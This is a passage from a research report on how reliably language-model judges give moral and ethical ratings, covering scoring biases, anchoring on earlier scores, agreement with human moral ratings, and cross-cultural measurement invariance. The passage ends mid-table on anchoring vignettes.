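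Asking a judge for random numbers is another way to find which ones it over-produces. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, prompted models for random integers within the range of the scale and recorded the probability of each. They made over-produced numbers less likely as scores, and under-produced numbers more likely. If a model picks 4 half the time when six numbers should be equally likely, the correction at full strength divides the odds of a 4 by three relative to a number the model picks one time in six.

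The better of two versions included a description of the rating task in the request for random numbers. With it, the average correlation for five small models rose from 0.344 to 0.380 on summaries and from 0.619 to 0.715 on sentence similarity. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 0.075 to 0.470, while Qwen2.5-14B, already at 0.816, gained only 0.005. On the quality of AI responses, the task closest to what developers do with ethical ratings, the average rose only from 0.130 to 0.138. Both Asato and colleagues' method and contrastive decoding need the judge's internal probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal in full.

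### Showing the judge an earlier score

Some systems send a rejected answer back for revision and then to the judge again, with the earlier score attached. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how the earlier score affects the new one. Eight model judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also said that the text was a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark. The text was the same in both conditions.

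Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when given the extra information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 14 with GPT-4.1.

It is unclear how much of the effect came from the number itself. In a classic experiment that Kapetanovic and colleagues describe, people gave higher estimates after a wheel of fortune landed on 65 than after it landed on 10. On a creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's scores fell by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so it may have been responding to the rejection of the text rather than to the number. But on a summarisation task, its score rose by 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score. The GPT-4.1 experiment had no condition that paired a revision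 notice with an irrelevant number, so it can't separate the effect of the number from that of the rejection.

A developer who pays for a second rating usually wants an independent one, and the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of a panel assumes that one rater's errors don't affect the next rater's. Still, one could defend the judges, since an earlier rejection by a competent marker is some evidence that a text is bad, and nobody told them that the scores were random.

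The researchers tried two fixes on the summarisation task. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier score stopped its ratings from depending on the size of that score, but the average rating still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Step-by-step reasoning, the other fix, increased the drop to 0.63 points. The warning worked better in a test on 219 business messages that a classifier had sorted correctly. A wrong earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% without a warning and to 74.4% with one. The safest fix is to delete the earlier score from the prompt.

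### A perfectly repeatable judge

If a judge gives each response the same score on every run, with the prompt fixed and the temperature set to 0, its scores have no measurement error but can still be wrong. Its severity, its tendency to give certain numbers and its preference for the option labelled "(B)" are all part of its true score, meaning the average score it would give over repeated runs.

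Errors that a judge repeats can raise a reliability coefficient. In Zhu's experiment with science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5's mistakes were almost all lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of the points present. Its errors also clustered in certain questions and answers. Zhu calculated that if the errors had occurred independently at the same rates, the average KR-20 would have been 0.470 instead of 0.522. The coefficient rises because repeated lenience towards the same answers counts as a real difference between them.

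A good judge can also have a low coefficient. Some researchers use a dependability index, which runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of a pass mark. A reader could easily mistake it for the probability that a pass or fail decision is correct. Zhu's judge made the correct decision 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the pass mark, but its index was between 0.52 and 0.74. Even perfect marking scored only 0.54 to 0.68, because the index counts the small number of checklist items as a source of error.

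Ethics has no answer key like Zhu's, and the nearest substitute is a set of cases that hardly anyone would dispute. Oh and Demberg tested models on scenarios that involved no dilemma, and the models chose accurately however the prompt was worded. In real dilemmas, the same kinds of models had preferences that changed with the labels, so a judge can be accurate on easy cases and still be unreliable on hard ones.

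## Do model judges' ratings agree with people's?

The idea that a language model's moral ratings could stand in for people's owes much to *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, a short 2023 paper by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues. The researchers showed 16 example scenarios to GPT-3.5, then had it rate 464 others from five published studies. These scenarios ranged from shouting at a waiter to rescuing a person from an oncoming car. On a scale from -4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral), the model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. In one of the five datasets, the correlation was above 0.93 for every gender and age group.

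The researchers had doubted that a model could do this, and they checked that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorised the scenarios. They called the result one anecdote and warned that a model acts as a single participant, which reflects the average person better than it reflects the variety among people. Later work has mostly confirmed the high correlation, but has shown that it reveals less than it seems to.

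### What a correlation of 0.95 can hide

Grizzard and colleagues replied in *Scientific Reports* with *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments* (2025). For 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, they compared the average ratings from 940 people with predictions from GPT-4o and from text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 used in the 2023 paper. The correlations were again high, but according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model gave only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

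The last comparison is a little unfair to the models, because averages over many people nearly always differ in the second decimal place, whereas a single person using a 9-point scale can give at most nine different scores. The important question is whether the models' clumped scores still separate acts that people rate differently.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, had people and four models rate 30 of the scenarios from the 2023 paper, again from -4 to 4. They published the average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini for each scenario. These averages have a correlation of 0.99 across all 30 scenarios, but -0.09 among the 16 good acts and 0.56 among the 14 bad acts.

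The model could tell good acts from bad ones, but its ratings were almost no help in predicting which good acts people admired most. A rater who gave every good act a 4 and every bad act a -4 would also have a correlation of 0.99 with people's ratings. Chance differences between the human averages don't explain the model's poor match with people on the good acts, since nearly 190 people rated each act and the averages for the good acts ranged from 2.40 to 3.40.

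Because GPT-4o-mini's ratings of bad acts clump together, they separate minor wrongs from serious ones less than people's ratings do. People rated copying a classmate's answers in an exam at -2.24, and shaking a crying baby so hard that it suffered brain damage and nearly died at -3.49. GPT-4o-mini rated them at -3.80 and -4.00. A developer who used the model's scores as penalties would penalize the two acts almost equally.

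GPT-4o-mini's rating was more extreme than people's for 29 of the 30 acts. Its ratings were 3.77 points from neutral on average, compared with 2.88 for people. A test for overall bias would barely detect this, because the model's inflated praise largely cancels its inflated blame. The average signed difference between the model and people is only -0.15 points, while the average absolute difference is 0.89.

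Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported more favourable results in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, which answered the critics with new ratings from 727 Americans on 144 scenarios. Correlations between the models' ratings and people's ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. They also found that GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-3-32B did not rate significantly higher or lower than people overall, and suggest that newer models may be less prone to over- or underestimate people's judgments. But their test uses signed differences and mixes good acts with bad ones, so it would miss the exaggeration that Grizzard and colleagues reported.

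The size of the errors is more informative. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 1.39 points for GPT-3.5, 1.17 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.00 for GPT-5 and 0.75 for Qwen. Qwen therefore came closest to people's ratings, even though GPT-5 had the highest correlation with them. To see how much error is unavoidable, Dillion and colleagues split their human raters randomly into halves, whose averages differed by 0.23 points per scenario. That gap was statistically significant in every one of 1,000 splits, so a significant gap, or a count of such gaps like 52 out of 60, is weak evidence of disagreement by itself. But the models' errors were several times larger than the gap between the halves.

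Correlations, like reliability coefficients, also depend on how widely the items' ratings vary. Dillion and colleagues had two models predict the average worldwide answers to 36 survey questions about family life and gender roles. The correlation was only 0.68 for GPT-4.1 and 0.52 for Llama-3.3-70B, presumably because average opinions on such questions vary much less than ratings of rescues and assaults.

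### Small changes to the wording

Familiar scenarios are an easy test if a model's training data included similar sentences and people's reactions to them. Schröder and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of each of their 30 scenarios that kept most of the words but changed the meaning, sometimes by altering a single letter. Each of their 374 participants rated either the originals or the new versions. The researchers warned both people and models that some acts might seem bizarre and that the odd words were not mistakes.

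| Original act, then reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, then to shave him | -2.94, then 0.48 | -3.90, then -3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut to win a marathon, then running on the course to win it | -2.51, then 1.22 | -3.80, then -3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats, then rats | -2.78, then 1.24 | -3.96, then -1.59 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, then rightfully convicted ones | 2.60, then -1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
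| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree, then a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05, then 0.80 | 3.78, then 3.61 |

People's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average between the original and new versions, while GPT-4o-mini's changed by only 0.42. The correlation between people's and models' ratings fell from at least 0.97 on the originals to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new versions. Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, did no better than ordinary Llama (0.61 against 0.64). Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar text rather than similar meaning.

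Dillion and colleagues (2026) object that some of the new scenarios make little sense, so people's ratings of them are a poor target. When they asked people how confusing each scenario was, the new versions averaged 2.70 and the originals 1.45. The models' errors were 1.08 points larger on the new versions. This difference fell to 0.63 points after the researchers allowed for confusion. It fell to 0.44, and was no longer statistically significant, after they also allowed for how much people disagreed.

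The objection is reasonable for the kitten scenario but not for the rats, the marathon or the prisoners, which are clear. With only 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference runs from -0.21 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with both no difference and the whole of the original one. People may disagree about a scenario because it is morally hard as well as because it is badly written, so allowing for human disagreement also removes part of what the critics wanted to measure, as Dillion and colleagues partly concede.

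They also wrote 72 new versions, changing how much an act helped or harmed someone, how vulnerable the person was, or whether the act was intentional. The correlations for these were between 0.89 and 0.95, only slightly lower than the 0.97 to 0.98 for the originals. This is good evidence that models can rate unfamiliar scenarios. It is weaker evidence about the fault that Schröder and colleagues found, because those researchers' versions were designed to resemble the originals as closely as possible while meaning something else.

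The models that failed on the reworded scenarios were all built on systems from 2024 or earlier. Dillion and colleagues included GPT-5 but pooled its errors on those scenarios with those of weaker models. A developer can run the same test on a current judge with only a few dozen pairs of scenarios that differ by one decisive word.

### Twelve students, six models and three scales

The grading-scale study by Li and colleagues is one of the few to measure absolute agreement instead of correlation on moral material. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Mistral-7B, scored the same 150 items from six benchmarks. Twenty-five of the items came from MoralChoice, whose items each describe a situation and a possible action, such as refusing to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again.

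Every rater scored each item once on each of three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100) and could use fractions. The students' sessions were about a week or more apart, and both the scales and the items came in random order. The table gives the results for the moral items. The figures for one rater come from applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse to the published panel figures.

| | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
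|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 12 students | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Reliability of one student | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reliability of six models | 0.957 | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| Reliability of one model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ICC between the students' average and the models' average | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Average gap between the two, as a share of the scale | 9.5% | 10.5% | 9.7% |

On average, pairs of models agreed more closely than pairs of students, and the length of the scale made almost no difference to this. The models' closer agreement may reflect similar training rather than better moral judgment. The reliability of 0.949 is an estimate of how closely the average ratings of two similar panels of twelve students would agree. The models' average ratings agreed with the students' less closely than that.

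The same figures show how many students the model panel was worth. If one student's reliability is $r$, the ICC between the average of $k$ new students and the average of the original twelve should be about

$$\frac{r}{r + \frac{1-r}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{12}\right)}$$

With $r = 0.61$, the combined ratings of three new students should correlate at 0.88 with the original students' average, and those of four at 0.90. The six models together reached 0.89, so they predicted that average about as well as three or four new students would. They matched about two new students on the 0 to 10 scale and between two and three on the 0 to 100 scale.

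Using one model instead of averaging six would probably reduce agreement with people. Over all six benchmarks on the 0 to 5 scale, the models' average had an ICC of 0.853 with the students' average, compared with 0.816 for GPT-4o, the best single model, and 0.596 for Mistral.

Li and colleagues conclude that models and people agree most closely on the 0 to 5 scale. For moral ratings, the advantage is too small to rely on. The average gap differs by only one percentage point between the best and worst scales. With 25 items, an ICC of 0.87 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.73 to 0.94, though comparisons between scales are somewhat more precise because the raters scored the same items each time. When the researchers varied the temperature for two models, the 0 to 5 scale agreed best in most but not all cases.

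These scores also reflect more than ethical judgment, because the instructions required a single number that accounted for moral soundness, coherent reasoning, alignment with shared values and depth of understanding. In the paper's MoralChoice example, the action is a single sentence with no reasoning, so raters had to decide how to handle half the criteria.

### Where people disagree

Model judges can agree well with people on average but poorly on the cases for which people most want advice. Russo and colleagues, whose dataset of Reddit dilemmas supplied one of the estimates of human agreement above, asked models to judge whether the poster's behaviour was acceptable, as forum users had done. They put each dilemma to a model once for each human verdict, then compared the shares of "acceptable" answers. If 60% of the human verdicts and 90% of the model's answers were "acceptable", the gap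 was 0.30.

Of the individual models, GPT models agreed best with people, with an average gap of 0.25. A council that drew its answers from all ten models had a gap of 0.22. Agreement was close when at least nine in ten people gave the same verdict, but when people were almost evenly split, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models. In these cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict repeatedly, usually "acceptable".

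The GPT models' overall score is no better than that of a judge that always gives the majority's verdict, or of one that tosses a coin every time. The majority-following judge would have a gap of about 0.05 on the clearest dilemmas and 0.45 on the most divided ones. Its average would be about 0.25, because the dilemmas are spread almost evenly between those extremes. The coin-tossing judge would also average about 0.25, but its gaps would be largest on the clearest dilemmas. The GPT models' gaps were larger on dilemmas that divided people more, so they behaved more like the majority-following judge.

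Models' errors on numerical ratings also tend to be larger when people disagree more. In the 2026 data from Dillion and colleagues, each additional point in the standard deviation of people's ratings went with about one more point of model error. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because the average of people's ratings is less certain when they are more divided.

The campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners is an extreme case. People's ratings averaged -1.35, with a standard deviation of 2.93. An even spread over the nine points from -4 to 4 would have a standard deviation of only 2.58, so many people must have chosen opposite ends of the scale. Some may have thought of dangerous criminals going free, and others of prisoners serving harsh sentences for minor crimes. GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings averaged 3.81, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Neither average shows that people were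 divided.

The spread of a model's repeated answers is a poor guide to human disagreement, since it reflects the randomness of one model's output. When Dillion and colleagues asked models directly for the distribution of people's answers, or for their average and standard deviation, the estimates were generally much closer to the real distributions. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated at 0.53 with the true values, which is good enough to flag many contested cases but not to replace a survey. Predicting a particular person's answer is harder. When the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B details of real people, such as their age, sex, country, education and religion, its predictions correlated at only 0.28 with those people's answers to the family survey.

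A model's stated confidence is less useful than its estimate of disagreement. GPT-5's stated confidence was lower on scenarios that divided people (a correlation of -0.44 with the standard deviation of their ratings), but it was unrelated to the size of the model's error (-0.02). GPT-4o-mini's ratings tended to be slightly further from people's average when its confidence was higher. A developer who sends only low-confidence ratings to human reviewers would therefore catch some contested cases but miss many of the judge's errors.

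Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave. Ten values, led by autonomy, care and well-being, made up 81.6% of those in the models' explanations, while people's ten most common values made up only 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' values and 5.5% of people's. A model extracted these values from the text, and it may have detected them more easily in other models' tidy prose than in forum comments, but the difference is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

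### Loyalty and care

Some of the differences between models and people depend on the kind of moral concern. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models from six developers rate 116 short scenes from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). Most of the scenes showed somebody violating one moral foundation. In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those given by a nationally representative sample of Americans in a 2015 study.

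On average, the models were harsher than people about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and milder about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (roughly what this report calls purity). The largest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models were especially mild. Because the models were too harsh on some foundations and too mild on others, relative to people, adjusting all their ratings by the same amount would not correct this pattern.

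In 2023, Dillion and colleagues singled out two examples of disagreement between GPT-3.5 and people. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, while GPT-3.5 did not, and GPT-3.5 was harsher than people about killing enemies in war. In *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025), two of three models scored 3.3 on care, above the human baseline of 2.9, and the third matched the baseline.

Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers deliberately encourage. The employee in the example is, after all, telling the truth about his company. Kirgis did not test this explanation, and the study can't show which stage of training produced the differences. The baseline was also about ten years old, so some of the gap may reflect changes in Americans' views.

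For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. This is compatible with the finding that GPT-5's ratings correlated more strongly with people's than GPT-3.5's did. When a set contains rescues as well as assaults, a model gets a high correlation mostly by telling the two apart. Kirgis's scenes contain no good acts, so a difference of half a point between loyalty and care affects the results much more. A developer whose judge mostly scores questionable responses is in a similar position, and should check agreement separately for each kind of concern.

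### More extreme, or reluctant to use the top of the scale?

There is also evidence that models exaggerate people's moral preferences when choosing between outcomes. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, GPT-4 models mostly favored the same side as people in dilemmas about a self-driving car, but more strongly. Being human rather than an animal and being in the larger group each raised the probability of being spared by 0.6 when people chose, and by more than 0.9 when the models did.

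A value of 0.6 means roughly that people spared the human in 80% of cases and the animal in 20%. A model that always spared the human would score 1.0. It would look more extreme than people as a group, although most individuals might make the same choices.

Other findings suggest that models avoid the ends of a scale. On two sets of English essays in Sunkavalli's audit, all 11 model judges were relatively harsher towards the better essays. Fujinuma found that small Llama models gave far too many 4s, the midpoint of a scale from 2 to 6. Neither study used moral material, and the direct evidence on moral ratings mostly suggests that models exaggerate. The two kinds of finding are easier to reconcile than they appear, for several reasons.

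Researchers usually compare a single model's rating with an average over people. If six of ten people rate a rescue 4, two rate it 3 and two rate it 1, their average is 3.2. A model that rates it 3.8 on every run is more extreme than that average, but it never gives the top rating of 4, which most of the people gave. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the 30 original scenarios show much the same pattern. Nearly all its averages were more extreme than people's, but only four of the 30 were exactly 4 or -4.

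The response format matters too. A model limited to whole numbers can't answer 3.8, so near the end of the scale it must either give the extreme rating or stop a full point short. The meaning of the end point also differs between tasks. An essay may need to have no faults to get a top mark, while a model can apparently rate an ordinary wrong, such as cheating in an exam, as close to "extremely unethical". Models will also look mild if the set of test items has many violations of loyalty or authority, and severe if it is full of cruelty.

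To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the full distribution of a model's ratings with individual people's ratings of the same acts in the same format. A developer can already correct simple exaggeration by shrinking a judge's scores towards the neutral point. Multiplying GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the 30 original scenarios by 0.76 reduces the average gap between its ratings and people's from 0.89 points to 0.37. But this correction can't restore distinctions that the judge didn't make. After shrinking, the exam cheat gets about -2.9 and the person who shook the baby about -3.0, although people's ratings of the two differ by 1.25 points.

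## Does the same rating mean the same thing in different cultures and languages?

Many of the human ratings that researchers compare models with come from Americans or Britons. Suppose a developer has people in two other countries rate how harmful a chatbot's answer is, and the averages are 3.7 and 4.7. People in the second country may think the answer is more harmful, or people in both countries may think it is equally harmful but use the scale differently.

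Measurement invariance is the condition that rules out the second possibility: people in different groups who hold the same view give the same rating. Psychologists test for it with a model of how a view becomes a number:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the rating and $\eta$ is the latent view, an opinion that nobody can observe directly. The loading $\lambda$ is the number of points the rating rises for each unit of the view. The intercept $\tau$ is the rating when the view is zero, and $\varepsilon$ is error.

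Two groups can hold the same view of an answer and still give it different average ratings. Suppose both groups' view is a 4 on the underlying scale and the loading is 0.8 in both. If the first group's intercept is 0.5, its average rating is 0.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.7. If the second group's intercept is 1.5, its average is 1.5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.7. The one-point difference comes entirely from the intercepts.

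Researchers test three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | Technical name | What must match across groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure | Configural | Which questions belong to which view | Whether the concept takes the same form |
| Equal loadings | Metric | Points gained per unit of the view | Differences and relationships within each group |
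| Equal intercepts | Scalar | The rating that goes with a given view | Group averages |

(The "scalar" in the third name has nothing to do with single-number ratings.)

With equal loadings, researchers can compare differences between people within one country to those within another, even if the two national averages aren't comparable. Subtracting one person's rating from another's in the same country removes the intercept. A researcher can then test, for example, whether religious people are harsher than non-religious people by the same amount in both countries.

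The tests need several questions about the same view. Researchers fit the model to all the groups at once, first letting the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then forcing the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts too. At each step they check how much worse the model fits, often using the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. By a common rule, the added equality doesn't hold if the CFI drops by more than 0.01.

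These tests have a blind spot. Suppose a group adds $c$ points to an answer:

$$(\tau + c) + \lambda\eta = \tau + \lambda\left(\eta + \frac{c}{\lambda}\right)$$

The same average rating can come from people who hold a view $\eta$ and rate high, or from people who hold a stronger view and rate normally. With a loading of 0.8, an average of 4.7 could come from a view of 4 with an intercept of 1.5, or from a view of 5.25 with an intercept of 0.5. A single question can't separate the two. Several questions help only if the extra points are out of proportion to the questions' loadings, so that some questions look out of line with the rest. If a group raises its rating on every question in proportion to that question's loading, it will pass the test for equal intercepts, and the researcher will mistake a difference in how people use the scale for a difference in morals.

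### Questionnaires about moral principles

Most of the cross-cultural evidence concerns general principles. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, report that Iurino and Saucier (2020) examined a 20-item short form of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 27 countries and concluded that it lacked the invariance needed to compare them. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

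The problems began at the first level, where the expected structure of five separate moral concerns did not reappear. By contrast, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found support for the five concerns in 30 societies using the same short form. But the loadings still differed between WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, so even this more favourable result does not justify comparing national averages.

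Some of this may be due to the questions rather than culture. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a Dutch translation of the short form to 1,496 students at one Belgian university. The five-concern model failed there too, even though the study did not compare cultures. Internal consistency among the four questions on each concern was between 0.41 and 0.53, well below the usual standard of 0.70.

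The moral vitalism scale gives a cleaner test. It measures belief in good and evil as real forces that act on people, so it covers how people explain right and wrong, not how harshly they judge. In *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups*, Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues (2020) gave it to about 3,200 students. With five questions, the model fitted very well when each group had its own loadings and intercepts (a CFI of 0.992). Forcing the loadings to be equal across groups lowered the CFI to 0.947, and forcing the intercepts to be equal as well lowered it to 0.810. Both drops are much larger than the 0.01 the rule allows, so the scale passed the first level but failed the other two.

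*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 233 publications on measures of traits, values and beliefs, and found no instrument with full evidence of equal intercepts across cultures. A 21-item questionnaire on personal values came closer than most, with some of its intercepts equal.

### Ratings of particular acts

Ratings of acts might be more comparable across groups than ratings of principles, because "Kick a dog in the head, hard" leaves less to interpretation than "Loyalty is important". De Buck and Pauwels have some evidence for this. Their students also completed a scale that includes the dog item and asks how much money it would take to make them do each thing. The answers range from nothing, through amounts from €10 to a million euros, to "never for any amount". The five-concern model fitted this scale acceptably (a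 CFI of 0.94), and loadings were equal for men and women, which was not true of the questionnaire on principles.

But this comparison was between genders, and the students all shared a language and a university, so it doesn't test whether ratings mean the same thing across cultures or languages. The two instruments also agreed only modestly about the same people, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.50 between matching parts, so invariance in one is little evidence of invariance in the other.

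Few studies have tested whether moral ratings of a particular behaviour are comparable across countries. In *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse*, Lee, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 524 health professionals in California, urban France and urban China. They used six questions, scored from 1 to 4, to measure moral views of people who misuse alcohol or other drugs. The factor structure was the same in all three places, but the loadings were not equal, so there was no reason to test the intercepts. The researchers still compared the averages, and reported that the Chinese professionals moralised drug misuse more than the other two groups. That may well be true, but the comparison required equal loadings and equal intercepts, and neither had been established.

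Researchers can't run the test on a single question. *The immorality of too much money* (Trager and Atari, 2025), for example, asked 4,351 people in 20 countries, "Is it morally wrong to have too much money?", with answers from 1 (not wrong at all) to 5 (extremely wrong). Condemnation was strongest in Russia, Switzerland and Ireland and weakest in Peru, Argentina and Mexico. It also tended to be stronger in richer and more equal countries.

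That ranking assumes equal intercepts, which can't be tested with only one question. A much safer result is that, within countries, people who cared more about equality condemned excessive wealth more. The researchers measured each person's moral concerns against their own country's average, so a national habit of giving high or low ratings cancels out of that comparison.

### Why averages differ between countries

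Translation is one of many possible causes of the gap on the wealth question. "Too much" already suggests a fault in English, and its translation may suggest one more or less strongly. Sheppard and colleagues mention that "talkative", a harmless sign of an outgoing person in English, can be negative in Portuguese, Samoan or German. Translating a question back into the original language catches plain errors but can miss a shift in tone.

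People also differ in response style, which is a habit of agreeing, choosing the ends of a scale or staying near its middle, whatever the question. Researchers can detect a habit of agreeing by wording some questions so that agreement lowers the score. Rudnev and colleagues started with three such questions but dropped them because the eight-question version didn't have a consistent structure across the groups. Agreeing with any of the remaining five raises the vitalism score, and the researchers acknowledge that the scores probably reflect some of this habit.

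National averages on the MFQ-2, the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, show how much could depend on whether a rating means the same thing in different countries. Atari and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 3,902 people in 19 countries. It uses a scale from 1 to 5 and measures six concerns, with fairness split into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit). Japan had the lowest average on five of the six. The third and fifth columns below are calculated from the published averages.

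| Country | Care | Average of all six concerns | Purity | Purity minus the average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 4.18 | 4.19 | +0.01 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.73 | 2.63 | -0.10 |
| New Zealand | 3.84 | 3.22 | 2.58 | -0.64 |

Japan and New Zealand have equally low raw average scores for purity. Relative to their other answers, however, Japanese people give purity much more weight than New Zealanders do, and almost the same weight as Egyptians. The raw averages for care differ by 1.35 points between Egypt and Japan, but this gap reverses slightly when scores are measured relative to people's other answers.

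*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compares the moral values of Chinese and American models with those of people in both countries, makes a similar adjustment. It standardises each person's and each model's ratings so that only relative priorities remain. This removes differences in response style, but also any real difference in how strongly people feel about morality in general. If Egyptians do care more about all six things, this adjustment would hide it.

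A general Japanese reluctance to give high answers doesn't fit all the evidence either, since the Japanese students came fourth highest of the 28 groups on the vitalism scale. But on that scale people say whether they agree with a statement about the world, while on the MFQ-2 they say how well a statement describes them.

People asked to describe themselves probably compare themselves with the people around them. A man of average piety for his town may call himself moderately pious whether the town is devout or secular. Such comparisons can shrink or even reverse a real difference between countries. They could also affect answers to the wealth question, because people in a country with many billionaires may imagine a much larger fortune when they read "too much money". Trager and Atari reasonably chose not to name a sum, because wealth is relative, but this lets respondents in different countries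 imagine different sums.

Finally, different ratings may reflect a real moral disagreement. Atari and colleagues cite research among Brahmins in India, who thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. A better scale should still record such disagreements.

### Does equality have to be exact?

Exact invariance is hard to achieve across dozens of countries, and large samples make it easy to reject because of trivial differences. De Buck and Pauwels hold that group differences have no clear interpretation without invariance. Other researchers have looked for ways to compare averages when only some of the intercepts match.

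Under partial invariance, some intercepts may differ as long as at least two are equal. The researcher uses the equal ones to place the groups on a common scale and lets the others vary. The weakness of this method is that the researcher has to choose which questions to trust. If two questions share a mistranslation and three are sound, the researcher can't tell from the statistics alone which set is faulty. A researcher who lets one intercept after another vary until the model fits may also end up with a model that fits only that sample.

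Approximate invariance allows every intercept to differ a little. When Rudnev and colleagues required all five vitalism intercepts to be nearly equal, the model still failed. It passed when they let three of the five vary more. The national averages from this model correlated at 0.99 with those from the exact model, which had failed badly, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the ranking is wrong. But both models used the same five questions, all worded in the same direction, so a habit of agreeing would have distorted both sets of averages in the same way and they would still have matched.

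The alignment method, which Atari and colleagues used for the MFQ-2, is more systematic. It first fits the model separately in each country, without requiring any values to be equal across countries. It then looks for the national averages that leave a few large differences between intercepts and many tiny ones, rather than many medium-sized ones. If people in one country score a point higher than people elsewhere on two questions out of six, the method attributes the difference to those two questions and estimates equal national averages. If they score a point higher on five out of six, it estimates that they hold a stronger view and treats the sixth question as the exception. The method therefore assumes that most questions work properly in most places.

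By a rule of thumb, averages are comparable if no more than 25% of the intercepts differ notably. On the MFQ-2, only purity exceeded this limit, at 39.5%. The share was 5.3% for care, 11.4% for proportionality, 16.7% for authority, 21.9% for equality and 24.6% for loyalty. Each concern has 114 intercepts (six questions in 19 countries), and 28 of loyalty's differed notably, so one more would have put it over the limit. An earlier validation suggested that loyalty splits into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's country, which Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) plan to test in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*.

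Purity's failure is a problem because purity is the concern that varies most with culture. Its average ranges from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt, and it is the most strongly linked of the six concerns to a country's cultural distance from the United States. The question that varied most was whether people should treat the body "like a temple", an image that presumably means more in some religions than in others.

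The size of the differences matters more than their number. If Ireland and Egypt held the same view of purity, differences in scale use would have to account for 1.68 points on a scale that spans only four, which is hard to believe. But a small difference in intercepts could easily reverse the order of Belgium and Mexico, which score 3.01 and 2.81. Researchers who want to compare averages without exact invariance could report how large a shift in scale use would overturn each comparison.

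Defenders of imperfect scales also point to outside evidence. Rudnev and colleagues note that vitalism scores are higher in countries with a history of more infectious disease, as theory predicts, and take this as support for the scale. This is some evidence, but countries with more disease also tend to differ in wealth and schooling, which may affect how people answer questionnaires.

### Anchoring vignettes

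Another approach is to measure scale use directly. An anchoring vignette is a short description of a fixed case, which everyone rates alongside the question of interest. Since the case is the same for everybody, differences in its ratings should show how people use the scale. (The vignettes aren't meant to pull the other ratings towards them, though they may do so.)

Suppose people in two countries rate how wrong it is to call in sick to watch a football match, keep a library book a month too long, or beat up a stranger for fun.

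| | Library book | Calling in sick | Beating a stranger |
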